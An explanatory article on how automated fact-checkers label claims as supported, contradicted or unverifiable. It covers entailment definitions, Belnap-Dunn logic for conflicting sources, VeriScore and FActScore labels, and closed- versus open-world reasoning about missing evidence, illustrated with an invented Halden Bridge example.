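# Judging claims as supported, contradicted or unverifiable

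## Claims, evidence and textual entailment

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether the statements in a text agree with a body of evidence. Early work dealt mostly with fake news. Much current work deals with the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they produce fluent statements that are sometimes false. The software labels each statement *supported* if the evidence shows it to be true, *contradicted* if the evidence shows it to be false, and *unverifiable* if the evidence at hand does neither.

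Masano, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing a Japanese Verdict Prediction Dataset for Fact-Checking of LLM-Generated Texts*, describe the usual three steps. The system first splits the text into claims, which are statements short and self-contained enough to receive one verdict each. (A claim that carries a single piece of information is an atomic claim.) It then uses each claim as a search query to retrieve evidence, meaning passages that may bear on the claim. Finally, a verifier takes each claim with its evidence and returns a verdict. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of language-model training, uses a language model to extract atomic claims sentence by sentence, searches for the five most relevant Wikipedia pages for each claim, and gives the verifier the best five pieces of evidence. Because the verifier receives only what the search retrieved, it can label a true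 claim unverifiable when the search misses the relevant passages.

*EAVer* (2026) replaces the fixed sequence with a single agent that groups related claims and decides whether a search is worthwhile for each group. This saves computation by avoiding repeated searches for the same facts, but the agent still has to judge whether the evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither.

### Entailment, strict and loose

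Researchers were studying that last decision, as textual entailment, years before large language models existed. One piece of text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, when a reader who accepts the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true. Entailment is directional. "John bought a novel" entails "John bought a book", but the second doesn't entail the first, because the book might have been a cookbook. Recognising entailment is also called natural language inference (NLI). In fact-checking, the evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis.

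NLI is an imperfect fit for fact-checking. In most NLI datasets, someone wrote the hypothesis while looking at the premise, so the two share a topic, a time and people. A fact-checker starts with the claim and looks for a premise. Masano and colleagues point out that the two texts may then concern different events or years.

On the strict definition, which comes from logic, a premise entails a hypothesis only if it is impossible for the premise to be true and the hypothesis false. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) distinguishes formal entailment, which holds whatever the non-logical words mean, from semantic entailment, which holds given their meanings. For example, "Tom is thin" semantically entails "Tom is not overweight" because of what "thin" and "overweight" mean.

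Language processing mostly uses a looser definition of entailment than formal logic does. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, which describes one of a series of contests for entailment systems, says that a text T entails a hypothesis H if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". This definition allows some doubt, and because it relies on what a typical human reader would infer, it also allows common background knowledge.

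The two definitions give different verdicts on a pair from the first contest. The text describes a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed Cardinal Juan Jesus Posadas Ocampo and six other people. The hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. Strictly, this does not follow, since he could have been badly wounded in the shooting and died in 1994. The organisers raised this possibility in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) but still marked the pair as true, because the context implies a death in 1993. A fact-checker using the strict definition would have to call the claim unverifiable, while one using the loose definition would call it supported.

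Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018), collected further cases. "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France" for any ordinary reader, but only given the knowledge that Paris is in France. "Most of the passengers survived" leads readers to conclude that some died, though the sentence would still be literally true if everyone had lived. The strict definition is more demanding than ordinary readers are in these cases, but it is too generous in another. A self-contradictory text can never be true, so it can never be true while some hypothesis is false. It therefore strictly entails every hypothesis, including ones about unrelated subjects.

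The loose definition admits inferences that nobody wants to count as entailment. For example, a typical person who reads "Lions are dangerous" would infer "I am reading something right now". Korman and colleagues therefore propose that a typical reader must be *justified* in inferring what the hypothesis asserts from what the text asserts. The test then depends on what people would be right to conclude rather than what they do conclude. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* similarly objects that a purely descriptive approach, which it nicknames "entailment by democracy", may be fine for studying everyday language but provides no standard for calling an inference correct.

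That complaint has some force in fact-checking, since a checker ought to catch just the kind of claim that most readers would accept without question. But a checker that accepted only strict entailment would return "unverifiable" for many claims that any sensible person would accept, and Masano and colleagues consider this a real loss of usefulness. They therefore label the two kinds of support separately. In one of their examples, the claim is that Tenpyo culture, a period in Japanese art, reached its peak during the reign of Emperor Shomu. The evidence describes Tenpyo culture as the culture of Shomu's period. It doesn't mention a peak, but people normally name a culture after the period in which it flourished, so they label the pair "inferentially supported". They say a conventional three-label NLI scheme would label it neutral.

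Definitions of entailment still differ in how much certainty they require. The annotation instructions in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) require the hypothesis to be "definitely true given the premise", while the prompt in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) requires only that it be "most likely true". The same verdict on the same claim and evidence can therefore mean different things depending on the system.

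### From two labels to three

The European research network PASCAL hosted the first contest in 2005. Annotators marked each pair true if the text entailed the hypothesis and false if it did not, with half the pairs in each group. The label "false" was slightly misleading because it covered both hypotheses that the text ruled out and hypotheses on which the text had no bearing.

In 2007 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology added an optional pilot task whose possible answers were yes, no and unknown. Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007) write in *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* that its purpose was to distinguish hypotheses that a text shows to be false from those it leaves unknown. "No" therefore meant "contradicted" in the pilot, rather than "not entailed" as in the main task.

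The pilot reused the main task's 800 test pairs, so its labels show what the old negative label had contained. Voorhees (2008), in *Contradictions and Justifications*, reports 390 pairs without entailment, of which only 72 were contradictions. The rest were unknown, meaning that the text did not settle the matter. Across twelve submitted runs, systems recognised contradictions only 12% of the time.

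The main contest adopted three labels the following year. Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues (2008), in *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, describe a set of 1,000 pairs, 50% labelled entailment, 35% unknown and 15% contradiction. "Unknown" meant that the text was not enough to determine whether the hypothesis was true. In one such pair, the text reports that a tornado killed four people at a boy scout camp in Iowa, and the hypothesis is that it killed four boy scouts. It may well have, but the dead could have included adults. The organisers also rescored every three-label run with "contradiction" and "unknown" merged. The best run's accuracy rose from 68.5% to 72% because confusing the two merged labels no longer counted as an error.

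These contests had at most a thousand or so test pairs, too few to train a neural network. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The caption that might be true was labelled "neutral". For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as an example of a neutral caption. An SNLI neutral therefore adds a plausible detail to a scene that both sentences describe, unlike a search result that has nothing to do with the claim.

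The photograph also affected the other labels. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but are compatible if they describe two. Bowman and colleagues largely avoided this problem by tying both sentences to a single scene. A fact-checker has no photograph and has to work out whether the retrieved passage and the claim concern the same boat.

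FEVER, short for Fact Extraction and VERification, brought the three labels into fact-checking. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had annotators write claims from Wikipedia sentences and then alter many of them, for instance by negating them or swapping one person for another. Annotators who did not know which sentence a claim came from then looked for evidence in the introductory sections of Wikipedia articles and marked the claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". The dataset contains 185,445 claims. The third label applied when no amount of information in Wikipedia could support or refute the claim, whereas in the earlier datasets it meant that one given text neither supported nor contradicted a hypothesis.

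In practice, annotators were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. When experts went over a sample without a time limit, they found that the annotators had caught about 72% of the relevant sentences. Some "not enough info" labels could therefore be wrong because the annotator stopped searching too early. There are probably few of these, since only four of 227 examples checked by hand had the wrong label.

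FEVER was also stricter than the contests about background knowledge. The 2007 contest guidelines let annotators assume that a country's prime minister is one of its citizens. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators to leave such knowledge out. Their example pairs the claim "Shakira is Canadian" with a sentence that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer. FEVER's guidelines label this "not enough info" because a person can hold two citizenships, though many readers would call the claim refuted.

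The third label has thus never had one settled meaning, which causes difficulties even within a single dataset. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) objects that "neutral" groups together pairs on unrelated topics, pairs where the hypothesis is more specific than the premise, and pairs where something about the context of use blocks the inference. Two-label schemes also remain in use. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) allows only "supported" and "not supported". *Stick to What You Know* uses a two-label prompt to build its training data, and elsewhere uses a verifier that can also return "not known".

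Two kinds of verifier assign these labels today. An entailment classifier is trained on labelled sentence pairs to output probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) centres on one. A language-model judge is a general language model that receives the claim, the evidence and written instructions to return a verdict. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses one with a prompt that forbids outside knowledge.

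### The Halden Bridge

The difficulties a verifier faces are easier to see with an invented claim, such as "The Halden Bridge opened in 1932 and was designed by Ada Lund." Suppose the search could return any one of five sets of evidence, also invented.

| Evidence set | What the verifier receives |
|---|---|
| Full confirmation | "The Halden Bridge, a work of the engineer Ada Lund, opened in 1932." |
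| Date only | "The Halden Bridge opened in 1932." |
| Different date | "The Halden Bridge opened in 1934." |
| Off topic | "Ada Lund trained as an engineer and taught for many years." |
| Disagreeing sources | A local history: "Ada Lund's Halden Bridge opened in 1932." A newspaper: "Ada Lund's Halden Bridge opened in 1934." |

The claim is not atomic because it has two parts, the date and the designer. A thorough splitter would have cut it in two, but splitters often leave such sentences whole, and the verifier then has to give one verdict for both parts.

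The claim is supported by the evidence that fully confirms it and unverifiable from the off-topic passage. The evidence with a different date contradicts it if we make the small assumptions that both texts are about the same Halden Bridge and that a bridge opens only once. An annotator as cautious as FEVER's might hesitate over the second assumption, since a bridge can close for repairs and reopen. None of the three verdicts is obviously right for the date-only evidence or the disagreeing sources, and labelling schemes treat these cases differently.

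## What each verdict requires of the evidence

Let K be the set of statements in the evidence and c the claim. *INTEGROUND* (Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) treats verification as a query to K with three possible answers. The claim is supported if K entails c (K ⊨ c), contradicted if K entails the negation of c (K ⊨ ¬c), and unverifiable if K entails neither. The paper uses a strict standard of entailment, but the same three answers are available under a looser one.

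The verdict depends on K as a whole. One test claim is that Christopher Nolan directed a 2006 film in which Ron Perkins's character manages a hotel. One passage describes *The Prestige* as a 2006 film by Nolan, and another mentions Perkins's role in it as a hotel manager. The two passages entail the claim only when combined.

### Why "not entailed" is weaker than "contradicted"

K entails a claim if the claim is true in every situation where everything in K is true, and contradicts it if the claim is false in every such situation. If the claim is true in some of these situations and false in others, it is unverifiable. A claim that is false in at least one of them is "not entailed", which is a weaker condition than being contradicted.

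The claim that the Halden Bridge opened in 1932 and was designed by Ada Lund is compatible with the off-topic passage about Lund's training and teaching. But that passage is equally compatible with someone else having designed the bridge and with its having opened in 1950, so it neither entails nor contradicts the claim. The passage that dates the opening to 1934 does contradict the claim, because they can't both be true (assuming that there is one Halden Bridge and that it opened once). A verifier that treated every failure of entailment as a contradiction would report the writer's claim as false merely because the search had found a passage about Lund's teaching career.

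The date-only evidence gets the same verdict as the off-topic passage. It confirms the year but doesn't show who designed the bridge, so the whole claim is unverifiable. Contradicting a claim requires less evidence than supporting it, because a claim with two parts is false if either part is false. The 1934 passage therefore contradicts the whole claim, even though it doesn't mention Lund.

### When the evidence is inconsistent

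This scheme fails for the disagreeing sources. A bridge that opens only once can't have opened in both 1932 and 1934, so the two sources contradict each other. Contradictory statements together strictly entail everything, a principle logicians call explosion, so the sources entail both the claim and its negation.

It isn't just a quirk of the strict definition, since ordinary-looking steps of reasoning lead to the same place. Omori and Wansing (2019), in *New Essays on Belnap-Dunn Logic*, include an essay in which the logician J. Michael Dunn goes through the standard proof. Applied to the bridge, it runs as follows:

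1. According to the local history, the bridge opened in 1932.
2. Therefore either the bridge opened in 1932 or it is made of glass, since an "or" sentence is true if either half is.
3. According to the newspaper, the bridge opened in 1934, so it did not open in 1932.
4. That removes the first half of step 2, so the bridge is made of glass.

Dunn used to justify the last step to students by saying that "not p" rules out p as the true half. He came to agree with a student who shouted back that p *was* the true half, because the proof had assumed it.

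A definition that counts "the bridge is made of glass" as supported is useless for deciding which verdict is correct when sources disagree, even though no real verifier would reach that conclusion. Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that K is consistent, but nobody can assume that about a page of search results.

### Asking two questions instead of one

The fix is to ask separately whether some consistent part of the evidence entails the claim and whether some consistent part entails its negation. For the disagreeing sources, both answers are yes, because the local history entails the bridge claim and the newspaper entails its negation. For the claim about glass, both answers are no, because neither source alone bears on it.

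| Does some part entail the claim? | Does some part entail its negation? | State of the evidence | Bridge evidence | Usual three-label verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Support only | Full confirmation | Supported |
| No | Yes | Contradiction only | Different date | Contradicted |
| No | No | Neither | Date only; off topic | Unverifiable |
| Yes | Yes | Both | Disagreeing sources | Often unverifiable |

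*A capacity-based framework encompassing Belnap–Dunn logic for reasoning about multisource information* (Ciucci and Dubois, 2019) defines the four states in this way, treating each source as one consistent part, and calls them supported, rejected, unknown and conflicting. The method keeps disagreements between sources but confines them to the claims they affect.

The four states correspond to the four truth values that the logician Nuel Belnap proposed in 1977 for a question-answering computer whose informants might contradict one another. Omori and Wansing explain that each value records what the computer has been told about a statement: only that it is true, only that it is false, both, or neither. "Both" therefore means that the computer has been told that the bridge opened in 1932 and also that it didn't, not that both answers are true.

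Belnap ordered these values by truth and by information. The truth ordering has "true" at the top, "false" at the bottom, and the other two between them. The information ordering has "both" at the top and "neither" at the bottom. A three-label scheme that uses "unverifiable" for both conflicting and missing evidence therefore merges the two states that are furthest apart in information. This matters because a checker with no relevant evidence should probably keep searching, while one with conflicting evidence has to decide which source to trust. Some schemes separate the two states. For example, AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims, has a fourth label for conflicting evidence.

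Belnap's logic also blocks the proof about the glass bridge. The computer has been told both that the bridge opened in 1932 and that it didn't. The "or" sentence in step 2 counts as told true because its first half does, and the denial in step 3 also counts as told true. Nobody has told the computer that the bridge is made of glass, so step 4 moves from premises that are told true to a conclusion that isn't, and Belnap's logic rejects that step.

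### What counts as a part of the evidence

In *Logic for Equivocators*, the philosopher David Lewis agreed that a sentence and its negation can both be true *according to* a body of information, but disagreed about how people cope with this. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used these beliefs on different occasions, never all three together. Lewis proposed that an inconsistent body of information is divided into consistent fragments, and that something is true according to the whole if it is true according to at least one fragment. Each of the three beliefs is therefore true according to the whole, but their conjunction is not, because it is impossible. In Belnap's logic, an "and" sentence is told true whenever both halves are, so the impossible conjunction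 would be told true.

The two approaches can give different verdicts on a claim with several parts, such as the claim that the bridge opened in 1932 and Lund designed it. In a variant of the bridge example, the local history dates the opening to 1932 but denies that Lund was the designer, while the newspaper credits Lund but dates the opening to 1934. The evidence conflicts on both the date and the designer, so by Belnap's rules the combined claim is conflicting too. Ciucci and Dubois's definitions reject it, because each source entails that it is false and neither entails that it is true. Rejection seems the better verdict, since no source made the combined claim. A system that first splits the claim into a date and a designer would find two conflicts and miss that each source contradicts the whole claim.

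However, a checker that never combined sources would wrongly call the claim about Nolan and the hotel manager unverifiable, because no single passage entails it. If the checker can instead pick any consistent set of sentences, it can take the date from the altered local history and the designer from the altered newspaper, and so find "support" for a claim that both sources contradict. One compromise is to combine whole passages only when they are consistent with each other, which gives the right answer in both cases. But if two passages disagreed about the length of the bridge, the checker could not combine them on any other matter.

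Lewis also mentions a stricter standard, under which something must be true according to *every* fragment. This would work badly for fact-checking, because one off-topic search result would make a well-supported claim unverifiable.

*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) uses separate prompts to ask a language-model judge whether it can verify a statement and whether it can refute it. The judge relies on what it learned in training, with no supplied evidence, so "neither" means that the model's own knowledge doesn't settle the matter. The model could neither verify nor refute the statement that the discovery of America occurred in 1492, because there are differing views on who discovered America.

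On two sets of factual questions, asking both ways raised macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights each label equally, by about 6 percentage points over asking once. The judge abstained when its answers were inconsistent or uncertain, so some of the gain may come from skipping hard cases. Allen and colleagues also applied the method to a medication-safety database with 228 asserted and 712 inferred statements. They found 92 statements with evidence on both sides, including an inference that opioids are non-addictive. These contradictions did not spread through the database, whereas in classical logic any one of them would have made every statement in it provable.

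### VeriScore's definitions for claims with several parts

The two questions can also be put to each part of a claim. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, do this for VeriScore, a metric that checks claims against up to ten Google search results each. Their example of a claim with parts is "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S.", which they divide into the founding, the year and the place. A part needn't be a full sentence. The appendix to their paper defines four outcomes:

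- **Supported:** for every part, some piece of evidence supports it and none contradicts it.
- **Contradicted:** for at least one part, some piece of evidence contradicts it and none supports it.
- **Inconclusive (a):** for at least one part, no evidence supports it and none contradicts it.
- **Inconclusive (b):** for at least one part, some evidence supports it and some contradicts it.

Each part is thus in one of the four states from the previous table. A supported claim needs every part to be in the same state, while each of the other outcomes needs only one part to qualify. Here is how the original five evidence sets come out:

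| Evidence set | Date | Designer | Definitions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full confirmation | Support only | Support only | Supported |
| Date only | Support only | Neither | Inconclusive (a) |
| Different date | Contradiction only | Neither | Contradicted *and* inconclusive (a) |
| Off topic | Neither | Neither | Inconclusive (a) |
| Disagreeing sources | Both | Support only | Inconclusive (b) |

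Suppose a claim names a bridge's designer and the year it opened, and the evidence gives a different year, 1934, but has no information about the designer. This case fits the definitions of both "contradicted" and "unverifiable", and the definitions don't settle which takes priority. The right verdict is "contradicted", because if the bridge opened in 1934, the claim is false whoever designed it. Checking for contradiction before checking for gaps would give that verdict.

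The main text of the paper uses a looser definition, in which a claim is contradicted if any evidence contradicts any part of it, even if other evidence supports that part. A claim on which sources disagree would then be both contradicted and inconclusive, so the "contradicted" label would cover both plain errors and disputes between sources.

None of this affects VeriScore's own results. Song and colleagues' annotators found very few contradicted claims, so the metric merges contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" category. The overlap matters only to someone who uses the definitions to count contradictions.

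Checking each part of a claim separately can also miss how the parts are connected. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that winning a karate championship in 1968 "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a leading martial artist. Evidence for the victory and evidence for the reputation don't show that one solidified the other. The bridge claim has a simpler version of this problem. If one passage is about a Halden Bridge in Norway that opened in 1932, and another is about Ada Lund's Halden Bridge in Canada, each part of the claim appears to have support, but the passages describe different bridges.

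### Whether two texts describe the same thing

Mistaken identity can produce false contradictions as well as false support. The 1934 passage contradicts the claim only if we assume that there is one Halden Bridge and that it opened once. Without those assumptions, the claim would be unverifiable. For some events, it is plainly wrong to assume that they happened only once. "Lund lectured in Oslo in 1934" doesn't contradict "Lund lectured in Oslo in 1932", even if both sentences are about the same Lund, because people can lecture in a city more than once.

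Sometimes a claim is too vague to match to any particular event. Song and colleagues' annotators considered the claim that the journal *Nicotine & Tobacco Research* published a systematic review on sex differences in the reinforcing effects of nicotine in 2019. They marked it inconclusive because it doesn't specify which review. Taken literally, the claim is only that at least one such review exists, so finding one would support it. Contradicting it would be much harder, because a review with a different subject or date would just be another review. A checker would need something like a complete list of what the journal published that year. Another of their examples is the claim that archaeologists unearthed a cache of Roman weapons near the Colosseum "on a sweltering summer afternoon". A report of a find in winter wouldn't contradict this, since it might concern a different find.

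A claim and its evidence can describe different stages of the same process. Song and colleagues checked the claim that the chemical reactions inside a battery slow down as it discharges against a popular science article, which explained that reactions in the cells move electrons from one terminal to the other when a battery is discharged. The verdict depends on how the verifier reads "as" in the claim. If it refers to the moment when the battery starts to discharge, the article weakly contradicts the claim, because the reactions are then becoming active. If it refers to what happens as discharging continues, the article has no bearing on the claim.

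### False presuppositions

Suppose the claim is "Ada Lund's second bridge opened in 1940" and the evidence is "Ada Lund designed only one bridge." The claim presupposes, or takes for granted, that a second bridge exists. So does its ordinary negation, "Ada Lund's second bridge did not open in 1940."

The verdict depends on what the claim's negation means. If it means that Lund's second bridge opened in some other year or never opened, the evidence doesn't entail it, and the claim is unverifiable. If it means only that the claim isn't true, the evidence does entail it, and the claim is contradicted. Philosophers have long disagreed about such sentences. Bertrand Russell held that "The present king of France is bald" is false because there is no such king, while P. F. Strawson held that the question of whether it is true doesn't arise.

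A fact-checker has good reason to side with Russell here. The evidence rules out every situation in which the claim is true, and a reader who believed the claim would be misled about Lund's career. This reasoning applies only when the evidence shows there was no second bridge. If the search merely fails to find one, the claim is unverifiable.

### "First" and "only"

A claim that the Halden Bridge was the first steel bridge in its county is partly about every other bridge there. One earlier steel bridge in the county would contradict it. To support it, a checker needs either a source that calls the bridge the first or a complete record of the county's bridges that lists no earlier steel one. Ten search results that don't mention an earlier steel bridge don't prove there wasn't one.

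The contradicting evidence may also be hard to find, because it doesn't have to mention the Halden Bridge. "The Varn Bridge, the county's first steel bridge, opened in 1921" contradicts the claim, but a search for the Halden Bridge could easily miss it. Claims that use "only" have the same problem. A passage about any other bridge that Lund designed would refute the claim that the Halden Bridge was Lund's only one.

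Other words have the same effect less obviously. VeriScore found no support for the claim that a commander named Marshall ensured that a manoeuvre in the Philippines "was carried out flawlessly". A single recorded blunder would contradict "flawlessly", but supporting it requires a source that makes the same judgement or a thorough account of the manoeuvre. Song and colleagues note that such claims may have to be inferred from a large body of documents.

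### Reports of what someone said

"The mayor said that the bridge opened in 1932" is a claim about the mayor. Evidence that the bridge opened in 1934 suggests that the mayor was wrong, but it doesn't contradict the claim. If a splitter drops the words "the mayor said", it turns a true claim about the mayor into a false claim about the bridge, and the verdict changes from supported to contradicted.

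The same distinction applies to the evidence. The newspaper sentence "The mayor said that the bridge opened in 1932" entails that the mayor said so, but not that the bridge opened then, because the sentence can be true even if the mayor was mistaken. Likewise, "The mayor denied that Lund designed the bridge" doesn't contradict the claim that Lund designed it.

Changing one verb can change the verdict. "The mayor discovered that the bridge opened in 1934" commits the newspaper itself to the date, because "discovered" implies that the date is correct. The sentence therefore contradicts the claim that the bridge opened in 1932. If the verb were "believed", the sentence would only report the mayor's opinion and would not contradict the claim.

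## When the evidence is missing

When a claim isn't supported, it is usually because evidence is missing, not because evidence contradicts it. Song and colleagues had annotators check 320 claims from language-model output against Google results. The annotators found 176 claims supported and 9 contradicted, while the results conflicted on 7. The other 128 (40%) were inconclusive because the results neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim.

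### Silent sources, failed searches and uncheckable claims

Suppose a checker can't establish who designed the Halden Bridge. Perhaps no document in the collection it searches names the designer. In that case, a better search won't help, but another source, such as the county's engineering archive, might. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, explain why collections of facts have such gaps. Their source material may be incomplete, some documents exist only on paper or on web pages that nothing links to, extraction software misses facts, and curators run out of time.

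Instead, a page in the collection may name Ada Lund, but the search failed to return it. The fix is then a better query, a better ranking of the results, or more results for the verifier to read.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) examined how often evidence was missing from the archive and how often the search failed to find it. It used 99 real-world claims from AVeriTeC for which the original annotators had cited web pages. The archive contained every cited page for only 39 claims. The search found passages from all the cited pages for 9 claims, and the final selection of at most eight passages kept them for 6. Other pages may have held the same information, so these counts could exaggerate the problem. Extra searching did not reliably help. An agent that chose its own searches made about eleven model calls per claim instead of one. It scored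 42% on the AVeriTeC claims, compared with 36% for a single search, but 52% compared with 57% on a set of adversarial Wikipedia claims. Neither difference was large enough to rule out chance.

A system sometimes answers "not enough information" even when it has the evidence, and more searching would not fix this. In a control test, Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the large collections with small ones built from the annotators' own evidence. The system still gave that answer for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, and in 33 of those cases the language-model judge had received the complete evidence. The judge did not decide 15 of the 33, and automatic rules meant to block poorly grounded verdicts overrode it in the other 18.

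Some claims are not checkable because no evidence could settle them. For example, "The Halden Bridge is charming" is an opinion. Song and colleagues' annotators found similar statements among the "claims" extracted by SAFE, an earlier factuality metric, including "I am 1000% better" and "*All My Sons* has key themes". It makes sense to remove such statements before verification. VeriScore tries to do this, and it extracts about 2 claims per sentence from biographies but only 0.03 from fiction. A claim with an unclear reference may only need rewriting. "The bridge opened that year" becomes checkable once someone specifies the bridge and the year.

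Claims about personal experience are harder to classify. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) gives personal experience as an example of something public web pages may not cover, and lets annotators submit an empty list of evidence for "uncheckable" claims. "My grandpa assembled a TV", another of SAFE's extractions, is not an opinion, but it is uncheckable as written because nobody knows whose grandfather it is about. With a name added, it would be an ordinary factual claim that the web doesn't settle but a relative or an old photograph might. New evidence can therefore show that an unverifiable claim is supported or contradicted, while a claim that is not checkable has to be changed first.

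### Closed and open worlds

A checker also needs a policy for claims that its sources don't address. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) distinguished two such policies for databases. Under the *closed-world assumption*, a statement that does not follow from the database is false, while under the *open-world assumption* it is unknown.

Airlines use the first policy. If an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, everyone concludes that the flight does not connect those cities. Reiter's other example has four teachers, three students and a list of four teacher–student pairs, in which two of the teachers are paired with student B. If asked who does *not* teach B, most people would name the other two. Under the open-world assumption, the answer is nobody, because the database doesn't say that any teacher does not teach B. Someone would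 have to enter the eight missing pairs as negative facts. In most domains, negative facts far outnumber positive ones, so it is much easier to store only the positive facts and treat every omission as a denial.

This shortcut is safe only if the database is complete. If the compiler left out a pair because they didn't know whether a certain teacher taught student C, the shortcut would treat the claim that the teacher taught C as false when it should be treated as unknown.

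In the notation of the previous section, the closed-world assumption adds ¬c to the evidence K whenever c is a simple positive statement that K does not entail. The assumption covers only positive statements because a database with no information about the Halden Bridge entails neither that it opened in 1932 nor that it didn't. Without the restriction, the assumption would make both statements false.

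Even the restricted rule can produce contradictions. Suppose a source states that Lund designed either the Halden Bridge or the Varn Bridge. It doesn't entail that Lund designed the Halden Bridge or that Lund designed the Varn Bridge, so the rule counts both claims as false. Together, those two verdicts contradict the source. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent database that has no either-or statements of this kind. A timetable meets that condition, but ordinary prose often contains such statements.

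Razniewski and colleagues call the closed-world and open-world assumptions "extreme stances". Their sample database entry for Marie Curie lists Polish citizenship and a Nobel Prize in Physics. The question of whether Curie was an Australian citizen gets the answer "no" under the closed-world assumption and "unknown" under the open-world assumption. Here "no" is correct, but the entry also omits Curie's Russian and French citizenships and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so the closed-world assumption gives the wrong answer about those. The open-world assumption avoids that error, but it can never give the answer "no" when the database contains only positive facts.

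The compromise is to treat missing facts as false only in the parts of the database that someone knows to be complete. A curator who has entered every winner of the physics prize can record that the list is complete, and a physicist's absence from it then shows that the physicist didn't win. Software can sometimes estimate completeness itself, for instance by comparing the number of winners in the database with the total of 218 given in a text.

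### When silence is evidence

Few sources are complete, but many are thorough enough that an omission makes a claim less likely. Bayes' rule shows by how much. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true before anyone consults the source, and let *m* be the probability that the source would mention the claim if it were true. Assume that the source never states the claim if it is false. Silence is then certain if the claim is false and has probability 1 − *m* if it is true, so:

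P(true | silence) = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)]

With *p* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.95, this is 0.025 / 0.525, or about 0.05. With *m* = 0.3, it is 0.35 / 0.85, or about 0.41.

| Chance that the source would mention a true claim | Probability after silence, starting from 0.5 | Probability after silence, starting from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
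| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row corresponds to the closed-world assumption. In the top row, a claim's absence from the source is not evidence either way. The right-hand column shows that a claim with good independent support can remain fairly plausible even when a thorough source omits it.

The value of *m* depends on both the claim and the source. An official register of bridges would almost certainly give the year a bridge opened, while a travel article about the bridge could easily leave out its designer. Razniewski and colleagues define the *recall* of a database as the share of the true statements of a given kind that it contains. This share is a reasonable estimate of *m* for statements of that kind.

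A verifier usually sees search results rather than the whole source, so silence is weaker evidence against a claim. Suppose the source would mention a true claim 95% of the time, but the search finds an existing mention only 60% of the time. The verifier would then see a mention of a true claim 57% of the time, and silence would lower the probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to 0.30 instead of 0.05. Silence from several sources is stronger evidence only if the sources are independent. If the verifier had a 30% chance of seeing a true claim mentioned in each of three independent sources, silence from all three would lower the probability from 0.5 to about 0.26. Three websites that copied the same encyclopedia article provide barely more evidence than one.

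A probability of 0.05 never justifies the verdict "contradicted" under the strict definition of entailment, but it can under the loose definition if the source is thorough and the verifier has read all of it.

### "No such mention" in FActScore

*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduces a metric, FActScore, that splits a generated biography into atomic claims and reports the percentage that Wikipedia supports. The "not-supported" label covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims for which it has no evidence.

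To see what the not-supported label covered, they sorted 30 randomly chosen claims with that label from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search. In 13 cases, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the claim. They classed another 7 (23.3%) as "page-level contradiction", meaning that the error was apparent only after reading the entire page, often because the page didn't mention something it should have if the claim were true. Of the rest, 5 were subjective, 1 was irrelevant, 1 involved an inconsistency in Wikipedia, and 3 were annotation errors.

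In both published examples of page-level contradiction, the pages don't mention what is claimed. One claim is that the actor Julia Faye's notable films include *Cleopatra* (1934), but neither Faye's page nor the film's page mentions the other. The other claim is that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has donated money to various charities, and the comment on it is that Kang's page has "No such mention". An open-world rule would label both claims unverifiable. If all seven page-level cases are like this, the rule would reduce the contradicted claims in the sample from 20 (67%) to 13 (43%).

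The two examples are not equally convincing. A film's page normally lists its main cast, so the lack of any mention on two pages is fairly good evidence that Faye had no notable role in *Cleopatra*. Biographies often leave out charitable donations, so the Kang claim looks unverifiable on any reasonable estimate of *m*.

One of the annotation errors shows how this reasoning can fail. Annotators rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. Arbore's page doesn't mention it, but the newspaper's page does.

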